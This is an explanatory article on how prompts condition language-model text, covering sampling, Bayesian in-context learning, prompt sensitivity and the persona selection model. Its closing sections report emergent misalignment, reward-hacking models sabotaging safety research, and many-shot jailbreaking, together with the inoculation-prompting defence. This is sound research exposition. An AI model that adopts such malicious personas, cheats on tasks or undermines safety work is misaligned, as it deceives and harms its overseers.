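# How a prompt conditions what a language model writes, and why the result can be insightful, false or an echo of the user

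## What does a language model do with a prompt?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next, given the text so far. Software can write sentences, computer code or whole essays by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies this way. The prompt is the text a person types into the chatbot, together with any hidden instructions from the developer. The reply is a continuation of the prompt, so the prompt has a large effect on it. The reply may be insightful or false, and sometimes it is a more polished version of what the user already believed.

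### Tokens and the loop

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bowdoin College's *AI Glossary* puts a typical English token at four characters, or about three quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its usual size between 10,000 and 100,000. Models differ in where they cut text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 7, 2026, the new Claude Haiku 5.5 turns the same text into more tokens than before.

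The model's input, called the context, consists of the prompt, the conversation up to now, and whatever the model has already written of its reply. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one, which makes it positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which makes the results add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution.

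A separate step, called decoding, chooses the next token from the list. The simplest method is a random draw. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits joins the end of the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer context. This repeats until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and two people who send identical prompts can get different replies because the draws are random.

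### From single tokens to whole replies

The probabilities of single tokens also determine the probability of any whole reply. Write x for the prompt and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of a continuation. The chain rule of probability then gives:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is one entry in the next-token distribution that the model computes from the prompt and all earlier tokens of the reply.

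The table shows a toy model that can write only four words, *heavy*, *rain*, *snow* and *fell*, and is given the prompt "Last night". The second column lists invented probabilities for the first word the model writes. The columns to its right list the probabilities for the second word, given the first.

| First word | Probability | then *heavy* | then *rain* | then *snow* | then *fell* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
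| *heavy* | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| *rain* | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| *snow* | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| *fell* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The continuation "rain fell" has probability 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, and "heavy rain" has 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. "Heavy snow" and "snow fell" have 0.18 each. These four make up 87.5% of the probability, and the other twelve possible pairs make up the rest. The sixteen pairs and their probabilities are the output distribution for this prompt.

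Software that always took the most likely next word would write "heavy rain" and miss the most likely pair, "rain fell", because it would choose *heavy* without considering the second word. Drawing each word at random according to its probability avoids this problem, producing "rain fell" in 31.5% of cases and every other pair exactly as often as the chain rule requires. Aboulalaâ stresses that drawing one token at a time, without looking further ahead, still gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts.

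### What "selecting a region" means

People often describe a prompt as selecting a region of the things a model could write. The phrase has an exact meaning. Imagine every possible text, each with its probability before there is any prompt. Strike out all the texts that do not begin with the prompt. The remaining probabilities add up to p(x), which is less than one, so divide each of them by p(x) to make them add up to one again:

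p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

Here p(x, y) is the probability of a text that begins with the prompt x and continues with y. Dividing it by the probability of the prompt is called conditioning. If one text in a thousand opens with "Last night", and 315 in a million open with "Last night rain fell", then the conditional probability of "rain fell" is 0.000315 / 0.001 = 0.315, the same figure as before.

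Dividing everything by the same number leaves the ratios alone. "Last night rain fell" was a little over one and a half times as likely as "Last night heavy rain" before the prompt came in, and it still is afterwards. So conditioning does not itself favour any of the texts that survive. If a certain opening tends to bring rude replies, that is because rude continuations already held much of the probability among texts with that opening. (The wording of a prompt is also evidence about what kind of document or author it came from, which is how a few words can shift the tone of everything after them.)

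The region is a set of texts and has no particular location inside the model. The model computes the conditional probabilities directly, without going through texts and striking them out. The region also has no sharp boundary, because the softmax gives every token some positive probability, so a prompt makes most continuations extremely unlikely without making any of them impossible.

### Why the model cannot look the answer up

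The model does not search its training text for passages that open with the prompt. Most prompts appear nowhere in that text. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Even a training corpus of a quadrillion tokens would contain at most 10¹⁵ passages of that length. Apart from quotations and stock phrases, a prompt of a few dozen words is almost certainly new, so a table of counts from the corpus would give every possible continuation a count of zero.

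A neural network gets around this by applying what it learns from one context to others. Training adjusts its parameters, which number in the billions or more, to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the corpus. The network compresses each context into a list of a few thousand numbers, and it holds a list of the same length for each token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's score. Contexts with similar continuations end up with similar lists, so training on one affects the predictions for the others. The network can assign sensible probabilities to the next token in a weather report about an invented town because it has learned from reports about real towns.

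The result is an estimate, which I expect to be good where the corpus has many similar contexts. Elsewhere, its quality is hard to predict. Aboulalaâ also notes that the training objective is lopsided. A model that gave zero probability to a text in the corpus would incur an infinite penalty, while probability given to texts outside the corpus hurts the score only by leaving less for the texts in it. Trained models therefore spread some probability widely, which lets them write new sentences but also leaves a little probability on a great many bad ones. A high probability means that a text is typical, not necessarily correct.

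### Typical is not the same as most probable

A language model's reply is almost never the most probable continuation of the prompt, unless the reply is very short or the prompt almost fully determines it.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin is flipped 100 times, the most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and only one has 100. As a result, the number of heads falls between 50 and 70 in about 97% of runs, while the chance of getting all heads is about 6.5 in 10²³.

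The general version of this result is the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, and the entropy H is the average surprise per draw. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains that for a long sequence of N independent draws, nearly all the probability lies in a "typical set" of about 2^(NH) sequences, each with a probability of about 2^(−NH). For the 60/40 coin, H is 0.97 bits, so the typical set for 100 flips has around 2⁹⁷ members. The all-heads sequence is not in the set because its probability is too high.

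The formal definition of a typical set requires a stationary and ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in full in any single long sample. Most neural language models meet neither condition, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022). They instead hypothesize that people find text human-like when its total surprise is close to the model's entropy. They tested this on stories and news summaries from GPT-2 and another small model of that generation, using more than 3,000 examples rated by people. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it, and the badly rated stories were mostly too probable. This is a correlation, and the models are old, but the result is consistent with the coin example.

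Text can also be typical of the model without being typical of human writing. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) discusses a mathematical bound that allows even a very accurate model to have an entropy far from that of real text, and allows a larger gap for longer text. The bound describes the worst case and does not measure the gap for any actual model.

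### Temperature and repetition

Developers can push the draws towards the likelier tokens or away from them. The usual control is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales:

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy model, T = 0.5 moves the first-word probabilities from 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.49, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.01, while T = 2 flattens them to 0.33, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.12. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Similarly, the coin lands heads 69% of the time at T = 0.5, and near zero it lands heads every time, which a long run of real flips would almost never produce.

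Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, tends to produce dull and repetitive text. The classic demonstration is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had GPT-2 Large, then a leading model, continue the openings of web pages, and produced 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By this measure, 73.66% of the passages produced by greedy decoding were repetitive, against 0.28% of human-written ones. People seem to write the most predictable next word only for short stretches before choosing a less probable, more informative one. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

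Plain random drawing reduced repetition to 0.22% but often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to include at least one token from it. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, discards the others, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy model would lose *fell* as a first word and keep the other three. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) helped to partly explain why this works in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, where they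 proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability of occurring in true text.

The coin example explains why the most probable text is a strange thing to ask for, but not why that text so often repeats itself in a weak model. Holtzman and colleagues thought that larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to solve this problem, which now looks too pessimistic. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but frequent looping in open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On competition mathematics problems at low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%.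 Another small model, trained to imitate a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for the larger one. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so errors in learning must account for a good part of the difference. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

Deployed systems draw tokens at random. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, and that conversational systems normally combine temperature with nucleus sampling. For reasoning models, providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Some companies have begun to stop developers from setting the temperature. Anthropic tells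 developers that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets one can now return an error. The reply a user receives is therefore normally one random draw from the typical continuations, with the least likely tokens excluded.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Anthropic describes base models as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, which makes sense because the text after a question in a document is often another question. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, on people's judgments of which replies are better, or on rewards that software calculates. The assistant still computes a next-token distribution and writes one token at a time, but post-training has changed the probabilities.

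## How does a prompt narrow down the likely continuations?

A question containing the phrase "contraindicated in renal impairment" probably comes from a medical text, which in the training corpus is usually followed by more medical text. A question like "is it ok to take this w my kidney thing" looks like a forum post, and the next post may well be an anecdote about a relative. A model can predict both kinds of text well only if its predictions depend on which kind it is given.

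Many researchers describe what a prompt does as Bayesian inference, which uses probability to reason from evidence to hidden causes. Here the evidence is the context and the hidden cause is its latent source, which can be a kind of document, an author, a task or a character that the model writes as. On this account, the model behaves as if it inferred how probable each source is given the context, then averaged the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

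### The formula and an example

With x for the prompt and y for a continuation, as before, and s for a source:

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) × p(y | s, x)

p(s | x) = p(s) × p(x | s) / p(x)

The first line is the weighted average, and the second is Bayes' rule, which supplies the weights. The prior p(s) is the probability of source s before any prompt, p(x | s) is the probability that source s would produce prompt x, and the posterior p(s | x) combines the two.

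Suppose a model's training text came from only three sources. The table lists invented probabilities for two ways of asking the same question about a drug.

| Source | Prior | Probability of the technical wording | Posterior | Probability of the casual wording | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reference | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Forum | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
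| Advertisement | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

For the technical wording, multiplying each prior by the probability beside it gives 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0003. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0123, gives the posteriors. The medical reference has a lower prior than the forum, but its posterior is five times as high. With the casual wording, the forum is a hundred times as probable as the reference.

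Now suppose the reply states a dose in milligrams with probability 0.6 if the source is a medical reference, 0.1 if it is a forum and 0.05 if it is an advertisement. The reply to the technical question then states a dose with probability 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.5. The reply to the casual question states one with probability 0.1, although both people wanted to know the same thing.

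Drawing a reply at random from the averaged distribution is the same as picking a source according to its posterior probability and then drawing a reply from that source, so about one reply in six to the technical question would read like a forum post.

Each token in the prompt multiplies the odds between two possible sources by the ratio of the token's probabilities under those sources, so the evidence builds up quickly. Ten tokens that are each twice as likely in a medical reference as on a forum multiply the odds in favor of the medical reference by 1,024. An ideal reasoner would ignore a feature that is equally likely under every source, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

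The formula follows from the rules of probability for any text that comes from a mix of sources. A model that matched such text perfectly would follow the formula however it worked internally, even if it contained no list of sources. Real models match their training text imperfectly, so experiments are needed to find out how closely they follow the formula.

### Learning a task from examples

The Bayesian account of prompting grew out of the question of why language models can learn from examples in a prompt. If the prompt consists of the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the base model GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the context while its parameters stay fixed. This is surprising because nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples,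 and because the prompt is a very improbable text. Hardly any document goes straight from one person's nationality to another person's name.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model recognizes a pattern it learned in training. Short biographies, for example, typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict them well, a model has to identify the text as a biography early on, and the same ability lets it find the pattern shared by the examples in a prompt.

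They proved a version of this for an artificial setting. Each training document has a hidden concept, which corresponds to the latent source. A hidden Markov model generates the document by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each step, and the concept determines how likely each move is. The prompt contains n examples that share one concept, separated by, for example, line breaks. According to the theorem, as n grows, the model's top prediction becomes the one that somebody who knew the concept would make.

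The proof compares the right concept with its rivals. Relative to the right concept, the posterior weight of a rival is proportional to exp(n × r), where r is the average over the examples of

log [ p(example | rival) / p(example | right concept) ]

If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. With r = −0.69, each new example halves the weight, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten examples.

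The separators cause the difficulty. Every jump from one example to the next is a move that training documents rarely contain, and it may happen to favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require the right concept θ* to be distinguishable from every rival θ:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much evidence the j-th token of an example gives, on average, for the right concept and against the rival. The left side adds up this evidence over all the tokens in one example. The right side is an upper limit on the misleading evidence that the example's unnatural start and its separator can contribute. Longer examples help because they add terms to the left side, and the words of the questions count as evidence along with the answers. A rival too similar to the right concept to satisfy the condition also makes similar predictions.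 Under a further smoothness assumption, the extra error then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

The theorem also assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the concept behind the prompt. No separator can be much more likely under one concept than under another, and each example must start roughly as text would start after a separator. Finally, the right concept must give the prompt a nonzero probability.

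To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or had random transitions between tokens, so it seems to depend on the mix of concepts.

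Some results fit the theory less well. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas a calculation that treated the examples as independent would give the same answer for every order. In some settings, a prompt with no examples did better than a prompt with a few, perhaps because the strange format was at first more distracting than helpful.

The 4-layer transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training. The theory predicts this, since Bayes' rule can never give weight to a source whose prior is zero. But this makes the theory seem too narrow to explain models that cope with new tasks. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish between recognizing a skill from training and learning a new one from the prompt, and they report evidence of both. In one experiment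 they describe, transformers trained on a small set of linear functions behaved like a Bayesian reasoner choosing among those functions. Transformers trained on a larger set instead fitted a line by least squares, which also works for functions they had never seen. This is still largely consistent with the Bayesian account, because Bayes' rule gives the least-squares answer when every linear function is equally likely in advance and the noise is bell-shaped. The new functions still had to belong to the same general class as the ones in training.

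### Where the account is exact

The account is exactly right for one class of idealized models. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study "Bayes-filtered transformers", which learn from sequences produced by a process that draws a task at random from a known prior and then uses that task to generate the sequence. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, such a network's next-token distribution equals the posterior-weighted average.

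One of their test cases amounts to flipping coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely and the context shows seven heads in ten flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 2/3 probability of heads. A network can arrive at this figure without explicitly using Bayes' rule, because two thirds of the training sequences that open with those ten flips continue with heads, and the training objective rewards the network for matching that frequency.

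In such a model, the expected value of any measurable property of a reply, such as its politeness or error rate, is likewise an average of the expected values under the separate sources, weighted by each source's posterior probability. A new prompt can therefore change the model's behaviour by shifting weight between the sources or by changing what each source would write next.

Trained networks only approximate this. Baker and colleagues expect the formula to hold for long contexts if training errors are well behaved. Their latent tasks are also very simple, either fixed token frequencies or tables of which token follows which. Nobody has a list of the sources behind a web corpus or their priors. In 2024, Mao and colleagues noted that existing studies of skill recognition relied on synthetic data or pure theory.

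### Tests on real language models

It is possible to test for Bayesian behaviour from the outside, without knowing what the sources are. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised such a test for data whose order carries no information, such as the results of different patients in a drug trial. Take a model that has read n results. If it first invents some further results and then makes a prediction, the prediction should on average be the same as before, because invented results contain no new information. Formally, for every k:

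p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ)

The ideal coin predictor has this property, called the martingale property. After seven heads in ten flips, it generates another head with probability 2/3, which would raise its next predicted probability of heads to 9/13, or a tail with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 8/13. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before the generated flip.

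Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with simple synthetic data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, and warned against using a language model to fill in the missing patients in a trial, since the outcome could depend on which patient it filled in first.

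Their conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the test assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant in every source. Ordinary text contains many sequences whose order matters, such as lists that come to an end, trends, and coin flips invented by people who think tails is due after a run of heads. A model that gave some weight to sources like these would fail the test even if it combined them perfectly by Bayes' rule. The drift does show that these models, now several generations old, did not handle the data like a statistician who knew how the data was generated.

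Wrong answers in the examples provide a different kind of test. If a prompt contains ten sentences labelled positive or negative, and five of the labels are wrong, those labels are about 4,000 times as probable from a source that labels at random as from one that labels correctly 95% of the time. An ideal reasoner would need a very strong prior to keep believing that the labels reflect the sentences' sentiment.

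Yet *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped more by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to use. Even random English words in place of the real labels worked significantly better than no labels. Xie and colleagues' theory allows for part of this, because the questions in a prompt also help to identify the task. But the labels are evidence too, and the models seem to have used them much less than an ideal reasoner would. They recognized the task from its general appearance and then relied mostly on what they had learned about it in training.

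### Changes of wording and format

Details of a prompt that have no bearing on the correct answer, such as whether multiple-choice options are labelled with letters or numbers, can make a large difference to a model's test results. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

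Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. Testing software often compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, or searches its reply for an answer in one fixed format. A model may put most of its probability on other wordings of the correct answer, and the software then marks it wrong. The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed only in wording and layout. They scored the answers with the usual software where it existed, and also gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing.

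The scoring method made a large difference. For Gemma 2, an open model from Google, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when software scored the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The table shows how well the model rankings agreed from one template to another, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top, both columns cover the same four open models.

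| Benchmark | Agreement of rankings, software scoring | Agreement of rankings, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, whose scoring software can recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, the rankings were already stable without a judge. This supports the view that most of the apparent sensitivity in average scores came from the scoring.

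For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, either always right or always wrong. For the other 27%, at least one harmless rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Random draws cannot explain this, since the models always picked the most probable token. The changes largely cancel out in an average over many questions, so a benchmark score can be stable even when the answer a chatbot user gets to a single question depends on the wording.

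A judge is also a model with a prompt, so its verdicts might depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another company, the results on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, and the human markers mostly agreed with the judge. A bigger limitation is that they tested only small open models and light commercial ones, the newest from April 2025. Their figures don't show whether current frontier models are steadier, though they may well be.

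Some sensitivity to format is reasonable. In real text, numbered and lettered options come from somewhat different documents, so the format is weak evidence about the source, and changing it should shift the probabilities somewhat. But when a question is clear, a Bayesian reasoner with a realistic prior would rely almost entirely on its content.

### Prompts that lean towards an answer

A prompt can also favour one of the possible answers without adding any facts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, tested this with pairs of sentences from SNLI, a standard dataset. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept the pairs the same and varied the instructions. One version was neutral, and the others drew attention to support, to conflict or to missing information. The model's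 answer changed between versions for 57% of the pairs with SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), 35% with Mistral (7 billion) and 24% with Qwen3 (4 billion).

The changes mostly went in the direction the instructions suggested. When the instructions emphasized conflict, Qwen3 identified 97% of the contradictions, up from 81% with the neutral version, and its overall accuracy stayed at 86%. When they emphasized missing information, it labelled 97% of the open cases correctly, but it missed almost half of the contradictions and its accuracy fell to 75%. Under the same instructions, Mistral found only 1% of the contradictions.

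Something similar happened when the models checked claims against a set of evidence sentences. When the prompt asked for evidence against a claim, Mistral recognized more of the refuted claims (30%, up from 11%) but fewer of the supported ones (38%, down from 71%). Changing the description of a whole task had a weaker effect. On questions that require two facts, Mistral's final answers were equally good whether the prompt presented the task as a direct question, a search for a connecting fact or a comparison. Qwen3's answers got noticeably worse only with the comparison prompt.

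On the Bayesian account, this happens because people who write "look for contradictions" usually have material that contains some, so a text that begins this way is more likely to go on to report one. The instructions shift the posterior even though the two sentences have not changed. Prompts that give the model the role of an expert rely on the same kind of shift. Another possible explanation is that all three models, which had been trained to follow instructions, simply complied with what looked like a request to report contradictions more readily. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a small number of handwritten prompts, so some of the effect may come from their particular wording.

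### Prompts that leave the task open

A prompt can narrow down the likely continuations only as far as the information in it allows. Somebody who asks "Is 400 mg too much?" may mean a dose for an adult or for a small child. If the context doesn't settle which, both readings remain possible, and the model randomly samples an answer to one of them.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a lower limit on the error that results. Their theorem considers K different tasks that a user is equally likely to have in mind. It assumes that no single response serves two of the tasks well: whatever the model predicts, its average loss over any two of them is at least δ. B is the maximum amount of information about the task, in bits, that gets from the user's intention through the prompt to the part of the system that produces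 the answer. If tasks from this set make up a share α of everything the user wants, then:

expected loss ≥ α × δ × [1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K]

with the bracket counted as zero when it is negative. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often anybody must guess wrong when a message carries too little information. With 1,024 tasks, for example, it takes 10 bits to pick out one. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket is 1 − 5/10, so any method of guessing the task is wrong at least half the time, and the loss averages at least half of δ on these tasks.

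Mguni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. Pain varies continuously, so each number covers a range of severities that might call for slightly different treatment. A model can do no better than assume the middle of the range, and neither a larger model nor more training data would reduce the remaining error.

The theorem is a mathematical result and does not measure how often real prompts fall short in this way. The limit is above zero only if B is less than log₂ K − 1, and both B and K are hard to estimate for an actual conversation. The limit would also apply to a doctor who received the same message and nothing else. A doctor would normally ask how old the patient is, and a chatbot can do the same. Mguni and colleagues list interaction and feedback, along with richer inputs such as images, among the ways to give the model more information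 about the task. A longer prompt helps only to the extent that the extra words narrow down what the user wants.

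## Does a chat assistant still continue text in this way?

Yes, the mechanism is the same. Chat software lays out the conversation as a transcript, and the model continues it as it would any other document. Researchers disagree about how to describe what post-training changes. A popular view is that it mostly selects one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can write as. This view can explain several surprising experimental results, but not everything that post-training does.

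### A chat is a transcript

Chat software puts a label before each turn, either the user's or the Assistant's, and ends the text with the Assistant's label. The model writes what comes next, and the software stops at the token that marks the end of the turn. If it didn't stop there, the model might go on to write the user's next message.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used this layout to turn a base model into a rough assistant without changing its parameters. The researchers placed 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's question. The assistant in these conversations was helpful, and the base model continued the pattern. In Bayesian terms, 14 helpful conversations in a row are strong evidence that the next one will be helpful too. The researchers also trained a model to give the same probabilities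 without the long prompt as it had given with it, a method they called context distillation. Training can therefore build the effect of a prompt into the parameters, where it takes up no space in the context.

Current assistants have had far more training than this, but they can still fall back into plain text continuation when the layout is missing or ambiguous. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual labels. The model closed the quotation mark and went on with the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for computer code, as if the request had been a line in such a file. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use in code that sends messages to a chatbot. It replied with the rest of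 a program like that.

### The Assistant as a character

A base model has to predict what people in a text will say and do. Marks and colleagues gave a base model a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continued the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. To predict that, it needed some representation of what David wanted and what Linda did not know.

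The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea at length in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which treats the model as a simulator and the characters as what it simulates. In the same year, Jacob Andreas argued that predicting text well involves inferring its author's beliefs and goals. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a chatbot's conversation is a kind of role play, and used a game of twenty questions to argue that the model need not have settled on a single character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic don't claim to have originated the general idea, but they named it the persona selection model and collected the evidence for it.

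Their central claim is that post-training acts as evidence about one character. The base model already has a distribution over what the Assistant might be like, including helpful, rude and manipulative versions. Each training example consists of a prompt x and a reply y that the developer wants. Versions of the Assistant that would probably give that reply gain weight, and the others lose it. With c for a version of the character, this is Bayes' rule again:

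p(c | training) ∝ p(c) × p(y₁ | x₁, c) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Post-training still leaves a distribution, which a conversation's context can narrow further. This would explain why a prompt with very many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply with one more, because the examples outweigh what post-training established. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

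They do not claim that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, that the model always stays in character or that it portrays the character well. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as Anthropic's syntax for operating software tools, which no character in the training corpus knew. They consider it an open question whether the Assistant's traits are enough to explain everything a chatbot does.

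### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, it happens because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than average to be malicious.

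The table applies the formula to invented numbers. The second column gives the probability of each version of the Assistant before training, and the third gives the probability that that version would write a particular piece of sabotaged code.

| Version of the Assistant | Before training | Probability of the code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
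| Careless | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Real training changes a model much more gradually, but the calculation also explains how to prevent the effect. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three versions would supply it with about the same probability, so the example no longer favours any of them. Wichers, Tan and their respective colleagues reported in 2025 that when they changed the training prompts to request the bad behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting, training on the same replies no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the same pattern in a model that the company trained to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, unless the training prompts had explicitly asked it to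 cheat.

A sceptic could object that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory would have fitted just as well if the model had stayed harmless. This is a weakness, because Marks and colleagues are mostly explaining results that were already known. However, the theory only needs malicious behaviour to become more common than it was before training. Even if the malicious version in the table were no more likely than the careless one to write the code, its probability would rise from 1% to about 14% after one example, because the competent version would become much less probable.

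Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain in other ways. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Few modern writers use those names, so they are good evidence that a text is old.

Descriptions of an assistant can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

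### Borrowed traits

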